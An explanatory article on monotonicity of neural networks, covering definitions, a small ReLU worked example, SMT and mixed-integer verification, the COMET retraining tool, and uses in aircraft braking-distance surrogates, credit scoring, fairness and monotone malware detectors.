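# Monotonicity of neural networks and its formulation as a probability

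## What it means for a network to be monotone

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Sometimes the people who want the network know that its output should never decrease when a certain input increases. A network with this property is monotone in that input. Ordinary training does not guarantee monotonicity, so engineers who need it have to prove it afterwards, build it into the network from the start, or measure how often it fails.

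For example, *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) trains a network that uses a person's weekly working hours, years of experience and hourly wage to predict whether they earn more than $35,000 a year. If two people have the same hours and experience, but the network gives the one with the higher wage a lower score, it is wrong about at least one of them. We can tell this without knowing what either person actually earns.

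### One feature or several

Write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for the inputs, also known as features, and f(x) for the output. The network is monotone in feature i if, for every two inputs x and x′ that agree in all the other features,

xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Both inputs come from a fixed domain, normally a box with a lowest and a highest value for each feature. Sometimes the output should not increase with a feature. For example, a house price should not rise with the local crime rate. Such requirements need no separate theory because, as *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) notes, flipping the sign of the input reverses the direction.

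*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) prints a definition that omits the condition that the other features agree, so it compares any two inputs with xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ. Read literally, this is a much stronger requirement. If xᵢ is the wage, two people with equal wages and different hours satisfy the inequality in both directions, so their outputs would have to be equal, and the network could depend only on the wage. Boetius and Leue presumably meant the usual property.

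Often several features have a known direction. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, define monotonicity for a set S of features. A network f is jointly monotone in S if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i in S and the two inputs agree on all other features. Two inputs that meet these conditions but have f(x) > f(x′) form a violating pair.

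On a box, joint monotonicity in the features of S is equivalent to monotonicity in each of them separately. We can move from x to x′ by raising the wage first and then the experience. If neither step can lower the output, the two together cannot either. So if there is a joint violating pair, there is also a violating pair that differs in only one feature.

A violation of monotonicity may occur at inputs nobody checked. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants reoffend, with 13 features, four of which should be monotone. For one person in the data, they plotted the output against each of the four features in turn, and all four curves looked right. Yet they found another input that had a higher output than this person's, although it was no larger in any of the four features and equal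 in the other nine. The plots covered only four lines through one point, and the output decreased with one of the features somewhere off those lines.

### Pairs that cannot be compared

One input is below another in the componentwise order if it is no larger in any feature. Unlike the order on numbers, this order leaves many pairs unranked. For example, if one person works 40 hours at $20 an hour and another works 30 hours at $30 an hour, each is higher in one feature, so neither input is below the other. Monotonicity therefore places no condition on how their scores compare.

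Comparable pairs quickly become rare as features are added. If we draw two inputs independently and uniformly from a box with n features, all of them in S, the first is below the second with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The reverse is equally likely, so the pair is comparable with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is one half for two features and 1 in 512 for ten. If some features lie outside S, comparable pairs are even rarer, because the two inputs must match exactly in those features, and independent draws from a continuous range almost never do.

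This is one reason why searching a dataset for violations is a weak test. Most pairs in the dataset are not comparable, so they cannot violate monotonicity. Sivaraman and colleagues criticize isotonic regression, an older statistical method for fitting monotone functions, for the same reason. It works well only if the order ranks the training examples against one another, which rarely happens when there are many features.

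### Weak and strict versions

The definitions above describe weak monotonicity, which allows the output to stay level when the input rises. Strict monotonicity requires the output to rise whenever a chosen feature does. A network that ignores the wage is weakly but not strictly monotone in it, and so is one whose output levels off at the top of the wage scale.

Sources differ on whether monotonicity should be strict. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, calls it "inherently non-strict". Morettin and colleagues write the strict inequality f(x) < f(x′). The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the weak version and treats the strict one as an option that depends on the application. In its example of a house-price model, extra floor area should not lower the price, or perhaps should raise it. The weak version seems the better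 default because a plateau is often harmless and sometimes intended.

### The slope condition

For a differentiable function there is an equivalent condition on slopes. As Liu and colleagues state it, f is monotone in S on the box if and only if

∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 for every feature i in S, at every point of the box.

If the derivative is negative at some point, a small enough increase in the input from there lowers the output, which gives a violating pair. Conversely, the change in output along a line is the integral of the slope along it, so if the slope is never negative, the output cannot fall. A positive derivative everywhere is sufficient for strict monotonicity but not necessary. For example, x³ is strictly increasing even though its slope at zero is zero.

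### ReLU networks and a running example

Most work on checking monotonicity concerns ReLU networks. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, h = w·x + b, and outputs ReLU(h) = max(0, h), which is h if h is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is active when its output is positive.

The graph of a single ReLU unit is flat and then slopes. Sums and compositions of such functions are also continuous and piecewise linear, so the whole network is too. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also gives the converse, that any continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some ReLU network. Unless a designer restricts the network, for instance to non-negative weights, some of its pieces may slope the wrong way.

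Here is about the smallest interesting case, a function of one input on the interval from 0 to 1:

f(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.6) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.8).

On this interval x equals ReLU(x), so this is a ReLU network with three units. The two units that can switch on divide the interval into three pieces.

| Interval | ReLU(x − 0.6) | ReLU(x − 0.8) | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | inactive | inactive | x | 1 |
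| 0.6 to 0.8 | active | inactive | 1.2 − x | −1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | active | active | x − 0.4 | 1 |

The output rises to 0.6 at x = 0.6, falls to 0.4 at x = 0.8, and then climbs back to 0.6. The function has no derivative at the two kinks, but because it is continuous, the slope condition can be checked on each piece separately. The middle piece fails because its slope is negative. The inputs 0.6 and 0.8 are a violating pair, since the larger input gives the smaller output. The inputs 0.5 and 0.9 both give 0.5, which weak monotonicity allows and strict monotonicity does not.

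The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the number of pieces in a network may grow exponentially with depth, so a table like this one is infeasible for most networks in use.

The example also shows how a network can follow the general upward trend of its data and still decrease in places. The best-fitting straight line through this curve has a slope of about 0.5. Testing the network only at 0, 0.5 and 1 gives 0, 0.5 and 0.6, which doesn't reveal the decrease. *SMiLE* (2025), which presents a method for enforcing monotonicity and similar requirements, uses test curves like this one: y = x + α·sin(ωx), with α equal to 2, 3 or 4 and ω equal to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The first term supplies the trend and the sine adds a ripple. The slope is 1 + αω·cos(ωx), which can go negative when αω exceeds 1, as it does in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, αω is 0.8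 and the curve always rises.

Networks trained on real data also violate monotonicity. Sivaraman and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks, chose the best architecture for each dataset, and then searched for violating pairs that included a given test point. For Boston house prices, about 8% of the test houses belonged to a pair that violated monotonicity in the number of rooms. For a heart disease dataset, the figure was 99% for blood pressure and cholesterol taken jointly, although the network classified 85% of patients correctly. These percentages include violations of any size, so they don't show how far the outputs fell. One explanation the researchers offer is that a network can overfit to noise in its training data, which may not follow the expected direction.

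### Writing a network as a formula

Because a ReLU network consists of linear pieces, one can write it down exactly as linear inequalities joined by logical connectives. For a single unit with weighted sum h and output y, the formula is

(if h > 0 then y = h) and (if h ≤ 0 then y = 0).

The same thing with "or" reads: (h > 0 and y = h) or (h ≤ 0 and y = 0). Each equation is itself two inequalities, y ≤ h and y ≥ h. To encode the whole network, write one such formula for every unit, add equations that feed the outputs of one layer into the next, and join everything with "and". The example network becomes

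- h₁ = x − 0.6, and (if h₁ > 0 then y₁ = h₁), and (if h₁ ≤ 0 then y₁ = 0)
- h₂ = x − 0.8, and (if h₂ > 0 then y₂ = h₂), and (if h₂ ≤ 0 then y₂ = 0)
- z = x − 2y₁ + 2y₂, and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The solutions of this formula are exactly the runs of the network. Wurm observes that each unit adds a piece of constant size, so the formula's length is proportional to the size of the network. Smooth units such as the sigmoid have no exact encoding of this kind. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* instead encloses their curves in boxes. A proof that uses the boxes remains valid, but an apparent violation may be an artefact of them.

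An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that takes such a formula and decides whether any values of the variables make it true. It returns such values if they exist and otherwise reports that there are none, which amounts to a proof. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) describes an SMT solver as a SAT solver, which handles true-or-false logic, combined with specialised procedures for other subjects, here linear arithmetic.

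The two parts alternate. The SAT solver treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and proposes a combination that satisfies the logical formula. The arithmetic procedure then checks whether those inequalities can all hold at once. For the example network, the SAT solver might propose h₁ ≤ 0 and h₂ > 0. That would need x to be at most 0.6 and also above 0.8, so the arithmetic procedure rejects it, and the SAT solver excludes the combination and tries another. The other three of the four combinations pass the check and are the three rows of the table. With n units, there can be 2ⁿ combinations in the worst case. *Reluplex* (2017), an early solver designed for ReLU networks, gives this as the drawback of encoding them this way.

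### Why one input is never enough

A single input and output cannot show that a network violates monotonicity, because some monotone function, such as a constant, gives the same output at that input. The example network outputs 0.4 at x = 0.8, but so does the function 0.5x, which rises everywhere. Comparing this output with a second one, f(0.6) = 0.6, reveals the violation, since the output falls as the input rises. A negative slope at one point would also reveal it, but a slope is already a comparison between neighbouring inputs.

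By contrast, a single run can show that a network violates a bound on one output. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives an example from aircraft collision avoidance, where a network scores each possible steering action and its aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. If its aircraft is flying fast and the other aircraft is flying slowly at least 55,947 feet away, the score for doing nothing should be below 1,500. A score of 1,600 under those conditions violates the requirement, whatever the network outputs on other runs.

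Both requirements have a precondition, which the inputs are assumed to meet, and a postcondition, which the outputs must then meet. In the aircraft case, the precondition describes one input and the postcondition one output. For monotonicity, the precondition is that x is below x′ in the chosen features and equal to it in the rest, and the postcondition is f(x) ≤ f(x′). Boetius and Leue use the established term hyperproperty for a requirement that relates several runs of the same network. A hyperproperty is called a 2-safety property if two runs are enough to show a violation, as in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024).

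An SMT solver can still compare the two runs if the formula contains both. The engineer encodes the network twice, with fresh variable names in the second copy (self-composition), and adds the conditions x ≤ x′ and z > z′. For the example network, x = 0.6 and x′ = 0.8 satisfy the combined formula, with z = 0.6 and z′ = 0.4.

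## Why safety and fairness requirements ask for monotonicity

Engineers and lenders ask for monotonicity when they know which way an output should move but not its exact value. Nobody can predict exactly how far an aircraft will roll on a given landing, but touching down faster will not shorten the roll. This relationship also holds for inputs that no dataset contains, and a network trained only on examples may violate it.

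### Braking distance

An aircraft that could estimate its stopping distance during the approach could warn the crew when the runway is too short. Manufacturers already have physics models for this, and the authorities have accepted them. But these models usually need too much memory and computing time to run on board, as Ducoffe (2022) explains from work at Airbus in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*. Engineers therefore train a small neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate the physics model.

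The surrogate is more dangerous when it underestimates the stopping distance, because the crew may land and run off the end of the runway. An overestimate may lead them to abandon a landing that would have been fine. Ducoffe therefore equates safety in this case with over-estimation, meaning that the surrogate should never predict a shorter distance than the reference model. Ordinary training penalises errors in both directions equally, and the network it produced at Airbus predicted a shorter distance than the reference model on about 55% of test inputs.

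One remedy is to add a constant to every prediction. With a training method adapted to this shift, the Airbus team could guarantee, with very high confidence, that the surrogate under-estimates on at most 0.04% of inputs drawn from the same distribution as its data. However, the mean squared error rose from 5.3 to 94.

A constant shift cannot correct a wrong order, though. Suppose the network predicts that an aircraft will stop in 1,900 metres with all four brakes working and in 1,700 metres with one brake out, all else equal. Adding 100 metres to both gives 2,000 and 1,800 metres, so the aircraft with the failed brake still appears to stop 200 metres sooner. On a runway of 1,850 metres, the warning system would sound for the undamaged aircraft and stay silent for the damaged one. At least one of the two predictions is wrong, and if it is the one for the damaged aircraft, the error occurs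 when the crew most needs the warning.

Ducoffe lists monotonicity, which this literature calls "monotony", as a separate requirement. It is partial, meaning that it applies to only some inputs, and it constrains the network without reference to the physics model. The predicted distance should not fall as speed rises or as the brakes get worse.

The state of a brake is a discrete input, which takes one of a few values. The derivative test for monotonicity doesn't apply to such an input because there is no slope to compute, and Ducoffe notes that earlier work had dealt only with continuous inputs. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), a doctoral thesis written jointly with Airbus, states the requirement for a chosen subset of the discrete inputs and applies it to an aircraft with four brakes. The tutorial *(Hyper)Safety Certification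 of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* has since used this case throughout as an example to introduce the verification of properties that compare several runs.

Monotonicity also makes over-estimation easier to prove. Let r be the reference model and f the surrogate, both increasing with speed, and take two neighbouring speeds a and b, with a below b. If f(a) ≥ r(b), then for every speed x between them

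f(x) ≥ f(a) ≥ r(b) ≥ r(x).

One comparison thus covers the whole interval, and a finite grid of comparisons covers the whole range of speeds. Without monotonicity, either function could take any value between the grid points. Ducoffe reports that the team trained a monotone network on points chosen in a similar way, so that over-estimation follows. The network was very conservative. Its typical (root mean squared) error was 445.7, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary network with no guarantee and 302.6 for a network simply trained on distances with 300 added.

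Monotonicity is not yet a legal requirement. In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) write that formal verification of monotony "may become mandatory in future regulations". They present their method, which bounds the share of the input space where monotonicity fails, as a way to support a manufacturer's case for certification.

Airbus also uses surrogates for quantities other than braking distance. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, names partial monotony as a property required of surrogate models in general, although its experiments concern the stability of a network that predicts mechanical stresses from the loads on an aircraft. Stability limits how far the output may move when the input moves a little, while monotonicity limits only the direction. A very stable network can therefore still move slightly in the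 wrong direction, and a monotone one can add a kilometre to the predicted braking distance for an extra knot of speed.

### How long a part will last

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, has a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical component such as a bearing. Its inputs are measurements from several sensors over a window of recent time steps. The estimate lets maintenance staff replace the part based on its condition rather than on a fixed schedule.

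Bearing damage does not reverse itself, so if a measurement that indicates damage gets worse while the others stay the same, the predicted life should not get longer. An airline relying on a network that violates this could leave a bearing in service because its readings had deteriorated. The opposite error, predicting a shorter life for a healthier part, mostly wastes money.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and Collins studied this estimator in a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance) and published the results in April 2023. They investigated whether formal methods, which prove properties of a system mathematically rather than by testing, could supply evidence that a network meets EASA's certification objectives. According to *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a Collins presentation (Cofer, 2023), they checked three properties of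 the estimator: stability, robustness and monotonicity.

Cofer also explains why a manufacturer would want such proofs. Aviation software standards rely on tracing each piece of code to a requirement and on testing until every part of the code has run. Neither method works for a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement and a few tests can run the whole network without revealing unintended behaviour. A monotonicity requirement helps because engineers can state it for every input without knowing the correct output for any of them.

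ForMuLA did not make monotonicity a rule. EASA describes the report as a way to motivate the use of formal methods, and the report recommends no particular method or tool. Its summary refers to stability, robustness and "intended behaviours", a phrase broad enough to include monotonicity. According to the report, the tools also needed further development before they could handle larger networks.

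Collins released the estimator as a public benchmark, so there is a later measure of how far the tools have come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest in which verification programs race to prove or refute given properties of given networks. The Collins benchmark has three convolutional networks of different sizes and three kinds of property:

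- robustness, where between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%
- monotonicity, where inputs shift in one direction by 5% to 20%
- "if-then" rules, where certain input ranges must lead to a predicted life within a certain range.

The monotonicity properties are local. Each covers only shifts away from one point, which a script picks at random from the test data. Because the output at that point is a known number, a verifier can compare a single run of the network with it and doesn't need a second copy of the network. Such a property is much weaker than monotonicity over the whole domain. A proof for one bearing's readings and shifts of up to 20% doesn't cover a 30% shift or another bearing. It also doesn't show that the outputs for two shifted inputs are correctly ordered relative to each other, only that each is correctly ordered relative to the output at the starting point.

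The competition's original specification language could not express a property that applies the same network twice. Version 2.0, which the organisers introduced in 2026, is more expressive and allows several networks in one specification.

The tools proved 45 of the 62 instances in the Collins benchmark and refuted the other 17. Seven of the ten tools with results solved all 62. The scaling problem that EASA described in 2023 has largely gone away for networks of this size. But Ladner and colleagues do not break down the results by property, so it is unclear how many of the 17 refutations, if any, are violations of monotonicity.

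Two other benchmarks in the competition involve monotonicity. One contains networks used inside computer systems, for example to estimate how many rows a database query will return. A query that accepts a wider range of values cannot return fewer rows, and a database whose estimates break this rule may choose a slow way to run the query. The leading tool proved all 194 instances, which again mix monotonicity with bounds on the prediction error. The other is a new monotonicity benchmark for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks whose steering scores served as an example above. Four tools found counterexamples in all 50 instances. The organisers had no description of this benchmark when they published, so we don't know which input should move which score, or whether these violations would endanger an aircraft.

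### Credit scores and reasons for refusal

A lender's network computes a score from features such as income, existing debts and late payments. The score should not fall when income rises, and it should not rise with the number of late payments. A violation can lead the lender to deny someone a loan, and it makes the lender's explanation of its decision misleading.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons. Suppose a network gives an applicant with two late payments a score of 640, just under the cut-off of 660, and the lender names late payments as a reason. The applicant would take this to mean that there were too many. If the same network gives 665 to an otherwise identical applicant with three late payments, the notice is accurate only in the sense that the first applicant had too few late payments.

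Without monotonicity, applicants also can't rely on a better record to raise their score. The output of the example network in the previous section dips between x = 0.6 and x = 0.8. Suppose x measures the quality of a payment record and the lender accepts scores of at least 0.5. Then the lender accepts records between 0.5 and 0.7, refuses those between 0.7 and 0.9, and accepts again from 0.9 upwards. Someone at 0.65 who pays their bills on time for another year and reaches 0.8 loses access to credit, and would regain it sooner by missing a payment than by continuing to pay on time.

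This cannot happen with a monotone score, because improving an accepted record never lowers its score. If the other features are fixed, each feature has a single threshold. The lender can tell the applicant what it is, and going past it does no harm.

The law does not explicitly require monotone scores, although papers on the subject sometimes refer loosely to "regulation". The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In its example, a notice can give "length of residence" as the reason without adding that the residence was too short. A lender could comply with that wording even if longer residence lowered the score.

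The Act does contain one rule about the direction of age's effect. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but it may not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant, which Regulation B defines as 62 or over. In practice, an elderly applicant must score at least as well on age as the most favoured younger age group. Like monotonicity, this rule constrains the order of scores for two inputs that differ in one feature, but it does not require monotonicity in age, because the score may still rise and fall between 20 and 61.

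In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data. The court suggested that one way to provide this might be to explain how far different data would have changed the result. It did not require the score to be monotone, but such an explanation is simple for a monotone score and can be very confusing for one that rises and falls as an input increases.

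The demand for monotonicity therefore comes mostly from supervisory expectation and industry practice. US bank regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk asked banks to vary a model's inputs and check that the outputs stayed within an expected range. An examiner could reasonably object to a credit score that rises with missed payments, but the guidance did not set a test for this. Industry has been more explicit. When the scoring company FICO released home-equity credit data for a 2018 public contest on explainable models, it stated for each feature whether the predicted risk should rise, should fall, or could do either as the feature increased. The credit bureau Equifax has patented a way of adjusting a neural network until each input has a monotone effect, so that the company can derive the reasons for a refusal from the network.

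### The better-qualified person who scores lower

There is also a moral argument for monotonicity, which would hold even if lenders didn't have to explain their decisions. If one applicant is better than another in one relevant respect and equal in all others, giving the first a lower score wrongs that person. Wang and Gupta (2020) argue along these lines in *Deontological Ethics by Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, which includes the principle "do not penalize good attributes". A deontological principle concerns how one may treat a person, whatever the overall results, so a lender cannot justify the lower score by pointing out that the network is accurate on average.

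A single pair of inputs is enough to show that a score violates monotonicity, whereas showing that it is unfair between groups generally requires statistics about many people. The second input in the pair does not have to be a real person. The complaint will usually be that the applicant would have received a better score with a worse record.

The argument from individual fairness depends on agreement about what counts as better. Almost everyone would agree that fewer missed payments are better, but a longer time at the same address may be a merit or may just show that someone has not had to move for work. For features like this, requiring monotonicity in either direction builds a contestable judgement into the score, and the fairness argument is weak.

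I think a violating pair harms nobody if no applicant ever falls in the region where the score decreases, though a lender could rarely be sure that nobody will. A verdict of "not monotone" therefore leaves out how many people the violations affect and by how much, which matters morally.

### Malware that adds harmless content

Security differs from the other uses in that someone is looking for violations. A malware detector scores how suspicious a file is. Its features might include which system functions the file calls and which pieces of text it contains. A detector trained on examples learns that some features are typical of harmless software, and lowers the score when they are present.

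An attacker can exploit a malware detector by adding features to a malicious file that make it look more like ordinary software. Extra text at the end of a program usually doesn't affect what the program does, so the malware still works. Spammers have long done the same by padding their messages with innocent words. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber appended text from a video game to malicious files, and most of the files got past Cylance, a commercial antivirus product built on machine learning.

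A monotone detector blocks this attack. Suppose each feature is 1 if something is present in the file and 0 if it is absent, and the score f never falls when a feature goes from 0 to 1. Adding content can only turn zeros into ones, so if x is the original file and x′ is the padded version, then x ≤ x′ and f(x′) ≥ f(x). If x scores above the alarm threshold, so does x′, whatever content the attacker adds.

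Incer and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on more than a million programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. Their detector caught 62% of malware newer than its training data and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files. Its detection rate was about 13% below that of an ordinary classifier that could use any feature. Part of the loss is inherent, since a monotone detector cannot treat any feature as evidence that a file is harmless. Microsoft nevertheless reported in 2019 that it had added monotone models to its antivirus software. It ran them alongside ordinary models, which makes sense because ordinary models catch more malware when nobody is trying to fool them.

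The guarantee covers only additions. An attacker who can remove a suspicious feature, for instance by encrypting the part of the file that contains it, lowers the input values, and a monotone detector's score can then fall. The attacker could evade detection this way even though the proof holds. Incer and colleagues therefore also used only features that an attacker can easily add to a file but not easily remove.

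### What a monotone score can still get wrong

A monotone score can still discriminate between groups. Suppose a lender adds 50 points for men and one point for every $1,000 of income. The score is monotone in income, yet a woman needs $50,000 more than a man to reach the same score. A test for monotonicity in income would miss this because it only compares people who have the same values for all other features, including sex. The income classifier of Morettin and colleagues was also monotone but discriminatory.

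Monotonicity also doesn't guarantee that every sensible action raises a borrower's score. It describes how the score responds when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, but real actions rarely change only one feature. Opening a second credit card, for example, lowers the share of available credit a borrower uses, which should help, but also lowers the average age of their accounts, which may hurt. The inputs before and after are not comparable, so a monotone score may rise or fall.

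Sometimes the true relation is not monotone. Body temperatures of 33°C and 40°C are both dangerous, and a network that had to be monotone in temperature would get one of them wrong. The usual solution is to replace temperature with two features, the number of degrees above the normal range and the number below it, since risk should rise with each. This works as long as doctors agree on the normal range, but for many measurements the range depends on the patient.

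Deciding whether to require monotonicity is harder when the data contradict the expected direction. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated these patients more intensively. A model that relied on it could have recommended sending them home. Requiring the predicted risk not to fall with asthma would have prevented this, though it would have made the model somewhat less accurate on the records. Justifying that requirement took knowledge of how hospitals treat patients with asthma, which the records alone did not provide.

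## Proving monotonicity or finding a counterexample

An SMT solver can determine whether a ReLU network is monotone by searching for a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on both inputs. If it proves that no such pair exists, the network is monotone on its whole domain, including inputs that no dataset contains.

### The two-copy query

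The engineer puts two copies of the network into one formula, with inputs x and x′ and outputs z and z′. To check monotonicity in feature i, the engineer adds the constraints that xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, that all other features are equal, that both inputs lie in the domain, and that z > z′.

The example network from earlier, f(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.6) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.8), rises until 0.6, falls until 0.8 and then rises again. Each copy can be on any of three linear pieces, which makes nine combinations, and the condition x ≤ x′ leaves six. Within each combination both outputs are linear, so z > z′ becomes a single linear inequality.

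| Piece containing x | Piece containing x′ | z > z′ becomes | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | x > x′ | none |
| 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | x + x′ > 1.2 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| 0 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1 | x > x′ − 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.9 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | x < x′ | 0.65 and 0.75 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | x + x′ < 1.6 | 0.7 and 0.85 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | x > x′ | none |

The solver can stop as soon as it finds a solution to one combination. A proof takes more work because the solver must rule out all six. If we change both 2s in the network to 1s, the output stays level at 0.6 between x = 0.6 and x = 0.8 instead of falling. None of the six combinations then has a solution, so the new network is weakly monotone. To test strict monotonicity, the engineer would ask for x < x′ and z ≥ z′ instead, and the solver could return x = 0.65 and x′ = 0.75 as a counterexample.

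Sivaraman and colleagues point out that linear arithmetic over the real numbers is decidable, so a solver given enough time will always find a violating pair if one exists. The solver's answer applies to a network that computes with exact numbers, but real hardware rounds, so a network proved monotonic could still show a tiny decrease in output when it runs.

### One feature at a time

When a specification names several features, the engineer can check each one separately. On a box, raising the features one at a time turns any violating pair that differs in several features into a violating pair that differs in only one. The total change in the score is the sum of the changes at each step, so if raising three features together lowers the score by 0.06, at least one step lowers it by 0.02 or more. Checking k features takes k queries, which can run in parallel. In each query, the two copies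 of the network share all inputs but one.

The argument can fail if the domain is not a box and the values allowed for one feature depend on the others, because the intermediate inputs may then lie outside the domain. For example, suppose the inputs include monthly and yearly income, and the domain contains only inputs where yearly income is twelve times monthly income. No two inputs in the domain then differ in just one of these features, so neither single-feature query can return a counterexample, even if the score falls as income rises. The engineer would have to let both features rise together in one query.

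### Retraining on counterexamples

In 2020 Sivaraman and colleagues used these queries to build COMET, a tool that corrects monotonicity violations in a network's predictions at run time and can also retrain the network on the counterexamples it finds.

To correct the prediction for an input x, COMET uses a solver to find the highest output among all inputs that are no larger than x in the monotone features and equal to it in the rest. COMET then returns that output. The corrected function, called the upper envelope, is monotone because raising a monotone feature only adds inputs to the set that the solver searches. For the example network, the upper envelope rises to 0.6 at x = 0.6 and stays there. It is never below the network's own output, so it would suit an estimate of braking distance, where underestimates are more dangerous. The lower envelope uses the lowest output among inputs at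 least as large as x. In the example, it rises to 0.4 at x = 0.4, stays level until x = 0.8, and then climbs to 0.6.

The feature-by-feature shortcut doesn't work for envelopes. Suppose two features should be monotone and the network has an unusually high output at (3, 3). If the solver varies one feature at a time, it finds this input when correcting the prediction at (3, 5), because the two inputs have the same first coordinate. But it misses (3, 3) when correcting the prediction at (7, 5), so the corrected output may be lower at (7, 5) than at (3, 5). COMET therefore varies all the monotone features together.

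For retraining, the solver finds the worst violation on either side of each training example. COMET adds these inputs to the training data, trains the network again, and repeats the process for 40 epochs. The correct outputs for the added inputs are unknown, so COMET assigns them by a rule of thumb. In classification, each added input gets the label of its training example. In regression, the example and its counterexamples all get the average of their predicted outputs.

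Sivaraman and colleagues tested COMET on four public datasets. The networks had three layers with 16 hidden units per layer (12 for the fuel economy data). The error figures below are mean squared errors on test data.

| Dataset and monotone features | Ordinary network | With envelope | Retrained, with envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy: weight, engine displacement | error 9.33 | error 9.63 | error 8.89 |
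| Boston house prices: crime rate | error 14.37 | error 14.02 | error 11.07 |
| Heart disease: blood pressure, cholesterol | 85% correct | 85% correct | 86% correct |
| Adult income: weekly hours | 84% correct | 84% correct | 84% correct |

The envelope barely reduced accuracy. The evidence that retraining improves accuracy is weaker. The largest gain was on the Boston data, but the error there varied by 2 to 3 between splits, and there were only three splits.

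Retraining alone did not make the networks monotone. On average it removed 62% of the counterexamples around test points. It removed all of them for weekly hours in the income data, but only about a third for the two heart disease features together. When the researchers selected the retrained network with the fewest counterexamples, its envelope had a higher error than the original network's.

The guarantee thus comes from the envelope, which needs a solver call for every prediction. On the fuel economy data this added a few seconds, and the delay grew with the size of the network. That may be acceptable for a loan application but hardly for an aircraft on approach. Still, it is much faster than searching the whole domain for the worst violating pair, which took 48.29 minutes for a single feature on a network with only 36 hidden units. An envelope query is faster because it fixes one of the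 two inputs, while the pair search must vary both.

### Bounding the slope

Liu and colleagues, also in 2020, used the slope condition, which needs only one copy of the network. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aᵢ·ReLU(hᵢ) with hᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, the slope in feature ℓ is

∂f/∂x_ℓ = Σ aᵢ·wᵢ,ℓ·zᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if unit i is active and 0 if it is not. They look for the smallest value of this sum anywhere in the box. If it is zero or more for every chosen feature, the network is monotone.

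The search is a mixed integer linear program: it minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Let uᵢ be the highest value that hᵢ can take on the box and lᵢ the lowest, with uᵢ positive and lᵢ negative. Two constraints make zᵢ match the state of the unit:

hᵢ ≤ uᵢ·zᵢ and hᵢ ≥ lᵢ·(1 − zᵢ).

The first constraint forces zᵢ to be 1 when hᵢ is positive, and the second forces it to be 0 when hᵢ is negative. For the example network, the slope is 1 − 2z₁ + 2z₂. Its minimum is −1, reached when z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, for example at x = 0.7. The solver often doesn't have to find the exact minimum, because it keeps a lower bound on it as it runs, and the proof is complete once that bound reaches zero.

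A negative minimum is slightly less conclusive, because both values of zᵢ satisfy the constraints when hᵢ is exactly zero. For example, the function ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero everywhere, but at x = 0.5 the program may treat one unit as active and the other as inactive, and report a slope of −1. Running the network on two nearby inputs would reveal the error.

Liu and colleagues trained their network until it passed the check. They added a penalty for negative slopes, estimated at 1,024 random points in each training step, and multiplied its weight by ten each time the network failed. Penalising only slopes below zero always left the minimum slope slightly negative, so they changed the penalty to cover any slope below a small positive threshold.

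The slope of a deep network is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and the exact program needs a binary variable for each combination of units along a path. Three hidden layers of 20 units give 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations, and Liu and colleagues expected that solvers could not handle such a network within an hour. They therefore split deeper networks into pairs of layers and check each pair. If every pair is monotone, so is the whole network. A monotone network can still fail this check, because a decrease in one pair can cancel a decrease in the next, so they also apply the penalty to each pair during training.

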